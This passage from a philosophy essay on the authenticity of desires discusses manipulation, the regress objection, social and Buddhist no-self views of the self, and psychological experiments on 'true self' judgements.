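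Ahlin Marceta's test doesn't need a persisting self either, because a practical identity can be a pattern in someone's attitudes that lasts for some years. The test has to use the pattern from before the alien cause, because Beth's love of philosophy fits her new identity perfectly and would otherwise pass. This raises Talbert's question about the ten years again, since it's unclear how long her old identity keeps its authority.

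### Manipulators who are open, and manipulators who implant approval

If covertness is what makes a desire inauthentic, manipulation seems to stop threatening authenticity once the manipulator admits to it. Jack knows why he wants to bark at neckties, so the explanation of his urge isn't covert, and Colburn's definition, read literally, makes the urge authentic. Colburn would probably class it with unwanted cravings, which he thinks we might exclude on other grounds. But then Jack's rejection of the urge makes it alien, and its origin doesn't matter. If Jack knew the full explanation of the urge and was happy to bark, Colburn would apparently have to say that the desire was his. Colburn accepts something close to this when he allows that subliminal messages in the cinema might not make some unusual people's desires inauthentic.

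A manipulator could implant approval along with a desire. A cult, for example, might make its members devoted and also make them think that the conditioning was the best thing that ever happened to them. The philosopher Robert Young thought that people are autonomous if they still identify with their desires after learning where those desires came from. Christman objected that sufficiently fierce conditioning could control this identification too. He also doubted that coherence, even over a whole life, would help, because brainwashers could train someone to keep developing in the direction they had set.

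His solution is to disqualify reflection that something has inhibited or distorted. This is easy to apply if the cult keeps its members frightened and short of sleep. Erler (2013), in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, describes a subtler case, a gay man who grew up in a strict religious community. The man sometimes hears more tolerant views, but he discusses them only with fellow members, who attack them fiercely. Erler doubts that the man's rejection of his desires is autonomous, because he has never been able to give those views a fair hearing. Erler would require reflection to be minimally open and impartial, but not to reach the right answer. A woman could therefore think carefully about why society expects women to look attractive to men and still autonomously accept that norm.

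This helps with many real communities, but it doesn't help with Beth. She can consider other ways of life as openly as Ann can, but she thinks they are worth less than philosophy. Everyone's reflection starts from values they didn't choose, so the fact that Beth's starts from implanted values doesn't by itself show that it is distorted. To say that her starting point is worse than Ann's, we would already need to know that her values are not her own, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

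So a perfect manipulator can ensure that his victim passes any test that her own judgement decides. Mele's condition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on her opinion. But we may then have to tell a woman that her deepest values are not hers, even though she knows how she got them and endorses them after honest reflection. She could reasonably ask why it should matter that someone bypassed her judgement if she doesn't mind.

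### Athena

Perhaps a desire's origin matters because of what the brainwashers destroyed. Mele's more recent work seems to suggest this. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he imagines an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so, and who wakes up one day with the values of a ruthless killer. He thinks she isn't responsible for acting on them that morning, because manipulators suddenly reversed long-standing values for which she *was* responsible, without her consent.

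This is a negative condition because it requires only that a person lack a certain kind of past, whereas a positive condition would require her to have had a past of the right kind. Mele prefers the negative kind because of Athena, who is what philosophers call an instant agent. She magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and the ability to shed any of them. Suppose that the first thing Athena wants is to paint. She can explain what she likes about painting, and she would stop if she thought it was a waste of time. Although she did nothing to form this desire, it is difficult to see why it should be less authentic than another painter's.

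Mele doesn't claim that Athena is possible. On a view like Donald Davidson's, someone who appeared out of nowhere would at first have no thoughts. To avoid this problem, Mele also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of somebody's psychology. They live for at most a minute afterward. He is undecided about whether a minuteling is responsible for its first decision. But if any instant agent can be responsible, then responsibility doesn't strictly require a past, and it seems that authenticity doesn't either.

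The negative condition assumes that the same person exists before and after her values change, even though it mentions only causes and capacities and so seems to suit someone who denies the self. If Athena appeared with exactly Beth's new values, neither woman would have done anything to get them. If only Beth's are alien, it must be because she had different values before, and that is relevant only if the woman who wakes up is the same person who went to bed. If the brainwashing ended Beth's existence and a new person woke up in her body, that person is in the same position as Athena and has had nothing taken from her.

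Talbert can leave the question of identity largely open, because Ann can blame whoever injured her. A historical account of authenticity has to answer that question, but it can do so without a persisting self. Beth has the same body, and we can suppose that she keeps her memories, her friends and her command of English. A reductionist may well count that as enough continuity for the old values to have been hers. If the dean's team had replaced her memories too, she might be like Parfit's patient halfway to becoming Greta Garbo, and there might be no answer to whether her love of philosophy is alien. But in ordinary cases people plainly survive changes in their desires.

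### The four desires and their histories

Most of these historical tests could accept the sleeping man's desire to garden, even though someone altered his brain without asking him. The intruder bypassed his capacities for control, but on Mele's condition this compels him only if he can't shed the desire, and a taste for gardening is usually something a person can lose. The desire has an alien cause, but it passes Ahlin Marceta's test because it doesn't depart from his practical identity. On Christman's and Colburn's tests, the answer depends on how he would react if he learned the truth. He might resent the intrusion and still be happy to garden, but if the discovery would spoil gardening for him completely, the desire fails both tests.

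The cellist's case supports Christman's decision to revise his view. She resented her lessons for two years, and if she had noticed at twelve that she was starting to love music, she might have resisted out of spite. His original conditions would then count against a love she has had for most of her life. She easily passes the revised test, because she knows what the school did and is glad of it. Nothing about how she came to love music was covert, and the teachers didn't bypass her judgement in anything like the way the dean's team bypassed Beth's.

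A desire's origin is less helpful in judging the smoker's craving. The craving has no secret explanation, so Colburn has to exclude it separately, because the smoker repudiates it. Christman's revised test counts it as alien, but probably would whatever its history. Weimer discusses a case that Mele used to show that a good origin isn't enough. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin to experience the effects. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous, and finds that she can't stop. She chose her craving about as autonomously as anyone could, yet she is now its victim. Mele suggested that someone who rationally judges it best to shed a desire keeps it autonomously only if she can shed it. The smoker, like Alice, probably fails this condition even if the first cigarette was a free choice.

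The recommendation feed showed the man who wants a wristwatch more of what he was already watching, and he could have closed the app. This wasn't brainwashing, so Mele's condition probably doesn't apply to him unless the desire has become so strong that he can't get rid of it. The result of Ahlin Marceta's test depends on whether we list recommendation software as an alien cause, which people disagree about.

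Colburn's question, whether a desire depends on the person not knowing its origin, is more useful here. Suppose the man saw his viewing history, with the watch clips becoming more frequent each month because he lingered on them. If he laughed and said that he does love the little gears, the desire would pass the test. If he suddenly couldn't think why he wanted to spend so much money, the desire depended on his not knowing, and a rule that made apps explain their recommendations might have ended it earlier. He doesn't yet know how he would react.

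## The objection that nobody forms their own desires

If the man sees how the feed led him to want a watch, he will judge that desire by other things he cares about, such as saving money or good workmanship. But he didn't choose to care about those things either. Perhaps his parents taught him thrift and an uncle let him take clocks apart. If a desire is authentic only when an authentic self formed it, we have to ask what formed that self. Eventually the answer will be genes and other people, so it seems no desire is authentic.

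Noggle (2005), in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, compares a person to a state. An invading army can take over a state, and so can a usurper from within. Noggle thinks that addictions, phobias and implanted desires can be like usurpers. They are in the person's own head but don't come from her goals, values and beliefs, so she seems to be their victim rather than their author. The comparison raises the awkward question of how the first legitimate government got its authority, since no legitimate government appointed it. If authority could come only from an earlier authority, no government would ever have had any.

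Benjamin Wald, in a thesis on autonomy, follows Noggle in calling the principle behind this problem the *ab initio* ("from the beginning") requirement. It holds that whatever makes a desire autonomous must itself be autonomous. Wald calls a desire autonomous when it is the person's own, which is close to calling it authentic. Anyone who accepts the requirement has to keep looking for earlier autonomous elements or find one that makes itself autonomous. Wald thinks such an element would have to be uncaused or cause itself. If it were uncaused, the person would have adopted it for no reason, and if it caused itself, it would have to exist before it existed.

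### Hana's problem

In *Becoming authentic*, Mortimer (2025) develops the regress through the story of Hana, a young woman in her late teens. Her parents and community have always controlled her, and she comes to feel that they foisted her deepest values on her. To become her own person, she considers going abroad, going to college or getting a job. But if she chooses by her present values, her upbringing will still control her life indirectly, and she thinks setting those values aside would be just as bad.

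Her problem depends on four premises:

1. A person's authentic self is the part of her that resulted from her exercising control, authentically, over what made her who she is.
2. She exercises control authentically only if what she does expresses her authentic self.
3. Everyone begins life wholly dependent on others, with preferences and traits that come mainly from nature and upbringing, not from choice.
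4. The self is individual. Other people may shape it, but no other person is part of it.

It follows that nobody can have an authentic self. A child would need an authentic self to make her first authentic choice, but she couldn't have that self until she had already made an authentic choice.

Mortimer supports the first premise by continuing Hana's story. She marries into an abusive household and, out of fear, does whatever her husband and his family tell her. She has children, moves to a small rural town and joins a church, and these experiences change her character. The person she has become doesn't feel authentic to her. This suggests that control matters, but it is not enough. Frankfurt's unwilling addict chooses each dose in a thin sense, and he may lose his job and his home as a result, but his choices don't express who he is.

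For the second premise, suppose that years later Hana gets a chance to leave. If she follows her present values, she will be acting on values her abusers shaped. She can remember what she valued as a girl, but Mortimer denies that choosing by those values would be authentic, because she no longer holds them.

Innate traits don't provide a better starting point, since nobody chooses those either. Rebelling against one's upbringing doesn't provide one either. Mortimer imagines Kai, who grows up among homophobic people, comes to embrace his attraction to a friend, and leaves town to live openly as a gay man. Kai rejects the homophobia he grew up with, but he didn't invent the category "gay man", which arose partly from nineteenth-century doctors' attempts to treat homosexuality as a disorder. Mortimer concludes only that Kai's rebellion doesn't explain why he is authentic, not that he is inauthentic.

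### Which accounts the regress threatens

The regress doesn't threaten accounts that don't require desires to be self-made. For Frankfurt, Watson, and Arpaly and Schroeder, a desire is a person's own because of how it is related to her other attitudes, regardless of where any of them came from. A set of attitudes might make up someone's point of view even if none of them was authentic beforehand, just as an arch can bear a load even though none of its stones could stay up alone. Bratman can say that Ana's policies have authority because they organize her life, even if her mother taught her to make them. Colburn asks only whether the explanation of a desire has to stay hidden from the person who has it.

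Christman's original test is more vulnerable to this objection, because it depends on whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire. Wald points out that the person would have to judge this by values she already had, and we can ask the same question about those values. Eventually we reach a child too young to have any standards. There is also no fact about which standards she would have had without an upbringing, because no human being develops without one. Her upbringing has also shaped her adult standards, so using those instead doesn't avoid the problem. Wald gives the example of a child who has been brainwashed to value only obedience to God and approves of her upbringing much as members of a cult might approve of their conditioning.

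In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister defends Christman against a similar criticism. She describes Meredith, who decides to get breast implants after her much older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. Meredith may endorse the upbringing that taught her to care about such remarks. Killmister replies that if this upbringing instilled only some of her beliefs, she can examine those in light of the rest. If it instilled all of them, they now make up her self. Only someone who thinks a "true" self is hidden underneath could say they aren't hers.

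Killmister's reply seems right but limited, and she thinks Christman's conditions still need strengthening. The reply should especially persuade people who deny a persisting self, since they have no hidden self to appeal to. Its drawback is that the brainwashed child's devotion may turn out to be her own.

Mele's test has a different problem with childhood. He counts a capacity as bypassed even if it hasn't developed yet, so parents constantly bypass their small children's judgement. Bypassing amounts to compulsion only if the child can't later shed the resulting attitude. But Killmister observes that most people can't shed their love for their parents or their respect for evidence. Mele makes an exception for attitudes that a person's other, uncompelled attitudes support. The exception doesn't help, because a person needs some respect for evidence before she can assess anything, including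 whether to respect evidence.

Mele could instead say that nobody can bypass a capacity that doesn't exist yet. But his own example of compulsion is parents who terrify a small child with descriptions of hell, and by that reasoning they wouldn't be bypassing anything either.

### Growing into authenticity

Wald recommends giving up the *ab initio* requirement. He thinks autonomy coming from things that aren't autonomous is no more mysterious than life coming from matter that wasn't alive. Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, similarly argues that socializing a child creates an agent capable of autonomy, so it doesn't matter that she didn't choose her values autonomously.

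Mortimer objects that authenticity can't grow by small steps, because even the smallest step towards an authentic self requires some authentic agency, which in turn requires some authentic self. But a similar argument would show that nobody speaks French, since every native speaker learned it from people who already spoke it. This premise is nearly always true, and fails only near the beginning, where there is no sharp line between Latin and French. French arose anyway because Latin changed so slowly that parents and children always understood one another.

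Mortimer's first two premises may also be nearly always true of adults and false of small children. A girl insists on red boots at four, picks her own best friend at seven, and at ten gives up ballet for football over her mother's objections. Each choice draws on wants she didn't choose, but by the end more of her character has come from her own choices. To deny this, we have to assume that a choice can't be more authentic than the self that makes it, which is the *ab initio* requirement again.

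Anyone who answers the objection this way still has to distinguish good upbringings from bad ones, and can't do it by asking what the child would have agreed to, because she had no standards for agreeing. Wald makes the task easier by pointing out that the brainwashers could violate Beth's autonomy and still leave her autonomous. Parents can likewise wrong a child when they instill a desire that later becomes her own. It is still hard to say what a bad upbringing takes away, but plausibly it is some of the child's ability to reconsider what she wants.

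Adults who try to change face a similar puzzle, which Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts from Galen Strawson. If a person's new values are continuous with her old ones, she is only working out the implications of who she already was. If they aren't, she changes, but she doesn't change *herself*. Callard answers that the old and new values can be connected teleologically, through the goal the person is working towards. For example, a woman might go to concerts because she suspects that music matters more than she can yet appreciate. Her early efforts make sense because of the values she is trying to acquire, not just those she already has.

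### Creativity without a self

Erinakis (2016) gives a full version of the account based on creativity in his doctoral thesis, *The Openness of Self-Constitution*. He holds that a desire is authentic if it came about through a creative process, which he defines by its novelty and by the person's sensitivity to the intrinsic value of what she is making. He understands novelty psychologically, which presumably means that the result only has to be new to her. Erinakis denies that anyone creates from nothing, and he thinks that voluntary influence can enhance creativity, whereas manipulation, oppression and coercion bypass it.

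This avoids the regress because a creative process can start from existing materials without an authentic self to begin it. A boy who invents a game with his brother's old toys has made something new, even though he didn't make the toys. Hana could do the same with the values her parents gave her. A no-self theorist can accept this account because it doesn't require a true self.

But many desires that seem to be a person's own aren't creative. A father wants his daughter to be well, as almost every father does, and he may have wanted it from the moment she was born. Erinakis could call this desire non-authentic, his term for attitudes that are neither authentic nor inauthentic, but that would be an odd thing to say about what the father cares about most. Creativity may be one good way to make a desire one's own, but it is hard to believe it is the only way.

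### Making other people part of the self

Mortimer rejects the fourth premise instead. He thinks other people partly constitute the self, an idea he takes mainly from the Japanese philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, who calls it "Self-as-We".

Deguchi argues that nobody can perform any bodily action alone. Riding a bicycle requires a working bicycle, roads, the people who maintain them, the bicycle's inventors, oxygen and gravity. He then argues that the doer of an action is whatever is both necessary and sufficient for it. The doer of a sumo bout, for example, is the pair of wrestlers, because one wrestler isn't sufficient and a spectator isn't necessary. The doer of a bicycle ride is therefore a "WE" made up of everything the ride needs. If the self is the doer of actions, the self is also a "WE", and the "I" is one of its members.

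In Deguchi's view, one "WE" after another forms and disappears as a person acts, so a "WE" is not a persisting self. He also allows that a "WE" may really exist or may only be a useful way to explain actions, so a reductionist about persons could accept his view. Mortimer needs a stronger claim, because he says other people are literally parts of the self.

This claim lets him answer the paradox. Small children's authentic selves consist largely of the people around them, so children can act authentically by relying on those people. Hana's values at the end of her teens may already be authentic, because they may express a self that includes the people who raised her. If her values aren't authentic, she can think through her options with people she trusts and then make the final decision herself, as the head of an organization does after its departments have deliberated.

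This may not solve the paradox. If a child's authentic self includes her parents, we can ask how their selves became authentic, and then ask the same about her grandparents, so the regress runs back through generations instead of through one childhood. Mortimer could reply that a loving relationship can belong to an authentic self even if nobody authentically formed it first. But that gives up his first premise. Someone who thinks the self is individual could also give it up, and say that a baby's attachment to her mother is the baby's own from the start. So the paradox supports the social self less than Mortimer thinks.

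### Is an abusive family part of the self?

If other people can be part of a person's self, controlling people have an excuse. Hana's husband could say that when he decides where they will live, her self is deciding, because he is part of it. Deguchi's test for membership doesn't exclude him, since it counts everyone needed for an action, sometimes including people who want to hinder it, and Hana wouldn't have moved to the country without her husband. But Deguchi is explaining who acts, not which actions are authentic, and he discusses freedom, responsibility and other values in a separate work.

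Mortimer sees the danger, and says that Hana's bonds with her abusive family are probably too corrupt for any family member to be part of her authentic self. The case worker who is helping her escape can be part of it, because the two have become friends and think through her options together. Hana may still talk to her family to find out their plans, but she won't let them share in the decision. More generally, Mortimer thinks that relying on others is authentic when it lets a person exercise control over her life, and that how much she should rely on them depends on what she can do for herself. A small child's trust in her parents is authentic even if she copies them uncritically, but a capable adult who trusted people in the same way would not be expressing her social self authentically.

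This view gives a reasonable answer about many cults. A forty-year-old man who asks his leader whom to marry is relying on the leader as a child relies on a parent, even if the leader sincerely loves him. The view also implies that if a six-year-old is raised in the cult, her desire to please the leader may be authentic. This may be acceptable as long as she can outgrow that desire, but the cult may be raising her so that she never will.

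Companies can be harder to judge. Suppose a firm gives its young employees meals, friends and a sense of purpose, and a manager who cares about them advises them to put off having children. The manager and the employees trust each other, and the employees are capable adults who make the final decision. Mortimer would have to ask whether relying on the manager helps them control their lives or gives that control to the firm.

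That is a good question, but it makes sense only if we can tell an employee's control from the firm's. If the firm were part of her self, its control would be a kind of self-control. To exclude the firm, or Hana's husband, we need a narrower idea of the person as someone who can gain control or lose it to others. Once we have that idea, the social self seems to add little. Mortimer cites philosophers who argue that people become self-governing only through relationships with parents, teachers and friends. Someone who thinks the self is individual can accept this and also explain why the case worker helps Hana and her husband harms her.

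In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett draws the line more clearly by proposing that a person is autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. The case worker makes this more difficult, and a cult that cuts its members off from their friends makes it easier. This test doesn't require anyone to be part of anyone else. But it applies to a person's life as a whole and doesn't identify which of her desires are authentic. For example, a twelve-year-old is easy for her teachers to control, but she may still come to love what they teach her.

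### The test desires on the social view

The smoker wants to quit partly because of the children. If the children are part of the smoker's self, the wish to quit expresses that self. The craving doesn't seem to express any relationship of trust or care, so Mortimer can call it alien. But suppose the smoker took up cigarettes with old friends and still loves standing outside a bar with them. Then the craving expresses a relationship too, and it isn't obvious how the social view should weigh the friends against the children.

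The view works better for the cellist. The people who taught her and played with her helped to make her who she is, so her love of music can be authentic even though it didn't start with her. She didn't trust the school's judgement during the two years she resented her lessons, so her practising then probably wasn't authentic. But Mortimer allows that people can make something their own after others have foisted it on them, and she has clearly done this by thirty.

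The man who wakes up wanting to garden had no relationship with the intruder and no control over what happened that night. His desire is therefore inauthentic at first, but the rest of his self is intact, so he can authentically adopt it. Suppose the intruder was his wife, who hoped they would garden together. If anyone else is part of his self, she is, yet it would be absurd to conclude that he altered his own brain. Mortimer can reply that she betrayed the trust that made her part of his self, but this reply again relies on a distinction between what she decides and what he decides.

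Deguchi explicitly allows artificial intelligence and other artifacts to be members of a "WE", so the recommendation feed could be part of the self that comes to want a watch. Mortimer suspects that his own arguments extend to nonhuman things, but he doesn't claim this. On Mortimer's account, the man's reliance on the feed doesn't make the desire authentic, because the feed doesn't share the man's concern for the shape of his life. A friend might share it. If he told her about the watch, she might ask what he would give up to buy it. Mortimer thinks such a conversation does more than provide information, because by letting her share in the decision, the man would be expressing a self that includes her, whether or not he bought the watch.

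## The view that benefit and insight should replace authenticity

When the man tells his friend about the wristwatch, she asks what he would give up to buy it, not whether the desire is really his. Some philosophers who draw on Buddhism think we should treat all desires this way. In their view, we should ask how a desire affects people and whether the person who has it understands its causes. If we can answer those questions, it doesn't matter whether the desire is really the person's own.

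### Self-control without a controller

One objection is that people have to control their desires, and control seems to need a controller. The Indian Buddhist Śāntideva raised this objection against his own advice to resist anger, asking who resists what. In *Self-Control without a Self* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 2023), Chadha and Nichols take him to reject the question because it assumes a self, and to hold that we should ask instead how the resistance happens.

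Some scholars of Buddhism answer that a person exists conventionally, as Vasubandhu's pot does, and that this person does the resisting. Chadha and Nichols prefer not to give this answer, because in the Abhidharma only momentary dharmas cause anything, so a conventional person can't resist. They also think that believing in more or less lasting persons leads people to put their own futures first.

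Their account has two parts. The first is that decisions are "horizontal", which means that nothing above a person's desires chooses among them. Roughly speaking, the strongest desire wins. They borrow a comparison from Alex Watson, a scholar of Indian philosophy, who applied it to attention. The winner of a running race is whoever crosses the line first, and no referee chooses which runner that will be.

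Vasubandhu gave a similar explanation of why one thought follows another. When a friend of a woman's husband thinks of her, he next thinks of the husband, but her lover's next thoughts are more passionate. Each man's past impressions determine what he thinks next, without a self having to choose. Chadha and Nichols imagine that the lover has just become a novice monk. He wants to sleep with the woman again but also wants to keep his vow, and what he does depends on which desire is stronger.

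Chadha and Nichols add that an episode counts as self-control only if the desire that prevails accords with Buddhist values, such as patience and compassion. Without this condition, the novice would control himself whatever he did. Patience overcoming anger is therefore self-control, but not the reverse.

Frankfurt's account has no such condition. If a man identifies with his anger but acts on his calmer feelings, it implies that he lost control of himself. Chadha and Nichols think this is wrong. On their account, Huckleberry Finn seems to control himself when his sympathy for Jim overcomes his resolve to turn Jim in, although Huck thinks he has been weak.

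They admit that the account is chauvinistic. Stoics and Hindu sages also tell people to overcome anger, so Buddhists can credit them with self-control when they overcome it. But on this account, a Stoic who resists temptation out of piety towards the gods doesn't exercise self-control, because Buddhists reject such piety. This is hard to accept, since a Stoic who drags himself out of bed to pray seems to be doing just what a monk does when he does the same to meditate. It would be clearer to say that both men control themselves but that, if the Buddhists are right, only the monk does it for a good purpose.

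### Tired participants and the executive self

The horizontal account is partly a claim about psychology, and the psychologist Roy Baumeister's experiments on what he called ego depletion seem to count against it. Participants first did something that took self-control, such as trying not to think about white bears, and then worked on anagrams that had no solution. They did worse on the anagrams than people who had not done the first task. Baumeister concluded that both tasks use up one limited resource, which belongs to an executive part of the self. The philosopher Richard Holton used these experiments to argue that willpower is a faculty distinct from desires and intentions.

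Chadha and Nichols reply that the effect may depend on what people believe about willpower. They cite experiments by Veronika Job and her colleagues, who used questionnaires to nudge half of their participants towards agreeing that hard mental work is tiring and the other half towards agreeing that it can be energizing. The first group did worse on a later task that took willpower. In another study, people who already believed that willpower isn't limited showed no depletion. Job and Krishna Savani later found that Americans did worse after exerting willpower, whereas Indians, who tend to think that such exertion is energizing, did better.

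A horizontal account can include such beliefs. For example, someone who has done many pull-ups may think he will fail at the next one and so not try it, even though he wants to do it.

This weakens Baumeister's argument but doesn't show that there is no faculty of willpower. People's beliefs might affect how readily they use the faculty, as someone's belief that his ankle is weak affects how readily he runs on it. A better reply may be that the effect is doubtful, since researchers have had trouble replicating it, as Chadha and Nichols mention in a footnote. And even if people do have a faculty of willpower, it needn't be a persisting self, just as memory isn't one.

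The horizontal account also seems to leave Buddhists with no advice for a struggling novice, since they can't tell him to exert more executive control. Chadha and Nichols suggest that he change how he thinks about what tempts him. Psychologists have found that children are better at waiting for a treat when they think more abstractly about the marshmallow in front of them. Similarly, the Buddhist writer Buddhaghosa advised anyone angry with an enemy to mentally divide the enemy into parts and ask whether they are angry at the hairs of his head or at his nails. But monks who contemplate a rotting corpse to weaken their lust are thinking about bodies more concretely, as Chadha and Nichols point out, so abstraction can't be the only thing that helps.

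### Cummiskey and Repetti on who is free

A monk who has spent thirty years retraining his desires may be more than those desires. The philosopher Rick Repetti explores this possibility in *A Defense of Buddhism, Meditation, and Free Will* (2020), starting from a text in which the Buddha claims to think only what he wants to think. In the discourse on not-self, the Buddha argues that volitions are not self because people can't command them. Repetti suggests that, by this standard, someone who could command them would have a self. Buddhists usually describe their path as leading from the illusion of a self to the truth that there is none. Repetti thinks instead that ordinary people may lack a self and that the Buddha may have had one.

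Repetti presents this as a possibility and leaves the nature of the self open. But the argument for it has a gap, because even if a self could command its volitions, that wouldn't show that anyone who can command them has a self. Similarly, a house's owner can sell it, but so can an executor who doesn't own it. Chadha and Nichols can also explain the Buddha's mastery without a self. Once greed and anger are gone, nothing opposes his better desires, just as a man who dislikes cigarettes has no trouble refusing them.

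David Cummiskey objects that Repetti's meditator sounds like the agent in Immanuel Kant's and Korsgaard's theories, who can stand back from all her desires and commitments and choose by reason alone. Cummiskey agrees that people can stand back from any one commitment. A lawyer can ask whether to keep practising law, but she will judge this by other things she cares about, such as her children or her idea of justice. If she stood back from all of them at once, she would have nothing left to judge by.

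Cummiskey thinks that nobody is autonomous in Kant's sense, but that people are still agents because they have a point of view and can act for reasons. He calls their agency ego-less when they don't put themselves at the centre of those reasons. He also thinks a free agent must respond to good reasons as well as have control, since people can use control for any purpose. For a Buddhist, good reasons include the facts that everything changes and that no one exists independently of other things. Cummiskey expects someone who fully appreciates these facts to become less envious and hostile, and more compassionate.

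Repetti replies that he never claimed that the agent exists over and above the aggregates, and that he and Cummiskey agree about most of this. Both think meditation can increase people's control over their minds while weakening their sense of being a separate ego. But Repetti denies that losing the self would guarantee compassion, and points out that many violent animals have no sense of self.

A survey of Tibetan monastics supports his doubt. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues compared them with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied most strongly that the self continues through life. They also reported more fear of death than any other group, and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. People may accept a doctrine for years before it changes how they feel, so the survey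 doesn't show that Cummiskey is wrong about those who fully absorb it. But it suggests that giving up the belief in a self isn't enough to make people less selfish.

Repetti holds that the source of a desire doesn't matter to an accomplished meditator, because she can judge whether acting on it would make her mind freer. If Beth took this advice, she would stop asking whether her love of philosophy is really hers and ask how it affects her life. That seems useful for her. But Repetti also claims that an advanced meditator could control her own mind even if a mad scientist controlled her brain. This goes too far, since the scientist could presumably also determine what she approves of.

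### Insight instead of a sense of self

Some people who have electrodes implanted in their brains to treat an illness say that they no longer feel like themselves. Bioethicists have mostly taken this as a report about the patient's self or sense of self. Specker Sullivan, in *Insight and the No-Self in Deep Brain Stimulation*, thinks that the patient may only mean that something feels wrong. She makes three claims:

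- When people say that they, or others they know, are not themselves, this indicates that something is hindering insight into the causes of the person's mental states and behaviour.
- Insight into the causes and effects of one's mental states improves well-being and supports the abilities that autonomy requires.
- Insight is valuable both in itself and for what it leads to, so we ought to preserve it.

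For example, someone who never cycles in the rain may think of herself as a person who doesn't like challenges. If she notices that she avoids the rain because she is afraid of it, she can ask whether there is anything to fear. She doesn't have to decide whether caution is part of who she is. Similarly, if a woman starts to travel alone and her husband says he no longer recognizes her, he may mean that he dislikes the change. They can talk about why she enjoys travelling without settling whether the traveller is the real her.

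Specker Sullivan also thinks that appeals to the true self often take the place of an argument. People say that a treatment they don't want threatens the true self and that one they do want supports it, but we can't tell from either claim whether the treatment is good.

She considers three objections. The first is that the no-self view is an ideal for advanced Buddhists and not for ordinary patients. She replies that, on this view, nobody has a self, whether or not they have meditated. This is correct, but a doctrine that applies to everyone won't necessarily comfort a frightened patient.

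Another objection is that some patients do better if doctors help them rebuild a life story. Specker Sullivan agrees, and allows talk of the self as an occasionally useful metaphor. She objects only to treating the self as what is ethically at stake. Finally, critics may say that the self is central to Western culture. She answers that a culture's attachment to an idea doesn't justify it. That is a good answer, but it applies equally to the Buddhist values in Chadha and Nichols's account.

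Her first claim seems too strong. Jack knows why he wants to bark at neckties, and the smoker may know a lot about nicotine, but each has a desire that feels alien. They need to get rid of that desire, or at least stop acting on it, rather than learn more about its causes. Her second claim is plausible, though she supports it with examples and Buddhist philosophy instead of studies of patients. It also has exceptions, such as the woman who has always feared water and suddenly wants to swim. She doesn't know why she changed, and she seems no worse off for it.

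### Experiments on the true self

If people use "the true self" to express approval, their judgements about it should follow their values. Psychologists have found that they largely do. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies of how people judge others' behaviour. In the first, participants were more likely to think that behaviour reflected a person's true self if they considered it morally good. The second found the same tendency and showed that it depends on the participant's own values. In the third, it made no difference whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling.

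Suppose a Christian man is attracted to other men and believes that homosexuality is a sin. People who see nothing wrong with homosexuality tend to think that the attraction reflects his true self, while people who consider it wrong tend to think that the belief does.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies online with 803 Americans. When participants had to choose between fixed answers, the moral character of a change had a partial eta squared of 0.20, compared with 0.39 in the original study. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to other factors. So the effect was real but about half the size. Lee and Feldman also asked how far each change reflected the person's "surface self". Good and bad changes got almost the same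 average ratings, 47.4 and 47.6, according to their *Reply to decision letter #372*, a response to reviewers. So participants didn't simply attribute bad behaviour to the surface self instead of the true self.

Chambers (2025) summarizes the replication's other results in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*. Liberals and conservatives alike attributed changes more to the true self when the changes matched their own moral and political views. Participants also did so when changes fitted social norms, though this came from an exploratory analysis. One reviewer noted that participants had stated their politics before judging the cases and may have tried to answer consistently, but he doubted that this could explain such large effects. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists the study as the only replication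 of the original paper and counts it as a success.

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, De Freitas and colleagues found the same tendency in Americans with a low opinion of humanity and, to a similar degree, in samples from Russia, Singapore and Colombia. These studies covered only four countries. Strohminger, in *Nina Strohminger’s response*, defended research on the true self against critics, but granted that its universality was not yet settled.

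These beliefs may affect other judgements too. Earlier studies had found that people's moral views influence whether they think someone is happy, deserves praise or has shown weakness of will. In the five experiments in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), belief in a good true self helped to explain this influence. If so, ordinary people may be nearly as chauvinistic about self-control as Chadha and Nichols are.

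### What the experiments can show

The experiments are a reason to be careful with examples. Kristinsson's gay teenager counts against Frankfurt and Watson only if it seems strange to call him true to himself when he dates girls, and readers who share his community's values might find it natural. People may also agree about Huck Finn partly because nearly everyone now thinks he was right to help Jim.

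But the experiments don't rule out authentic desires. Jurors may be harder on a defendant they dislike, but their dislike doesn't change whether he robbed the bank. Participants also judged changes in other people, so we can learn little from the results about what someone means when she disowns her own craving. The results also don't explain why most people would call Jack's urge to bark alien, since barking isn't immoral.

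People's judgements may also be more reasonable than they look. *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, a commentary from the International Cognition & Culture Institute, discusses why people credit the true self when a violent drunk becomes a model citizen. Part of the reason could be that such men often regret what they do even while they are drinking. If so, their reform grew out of something already in them, and an account based on fit or on history could count it as their own without mentioning morality.

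The results support Specker Sullivan's complaint that talk of the true self can conceal a value judgement. But we might not agree more if we talked about benefit instead, because the people who disagree about where the Christian man's true self lies would probably also disagree about what is good for him.

### May someone implant a good desire in secret?

Suppose a doctor secretly gives a heavy drinker a lasting dislike of alcohol. His liver recovers, his children start visiting again, and he never wonders what happened. Most people would say the doctor wronged him, although she would have done well if benefit were all that mattered.

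Insight explains part of this, because he doesn't understand why he stopped drinking. But the doctor could tell him everything a year later, and he would then have both the benefit and the insight. Someone who wants to replace authenticity can say that she still wronged him by treating him without his consent. Secretly removing a mole would also have wronged him, but giving him a dislike of alcohol is more serious because it affects thousands of later choices, and he gives himself and his children a false explanation of every one. This seems a good account of the wrong, and it leaves open whether the dislike is really his.

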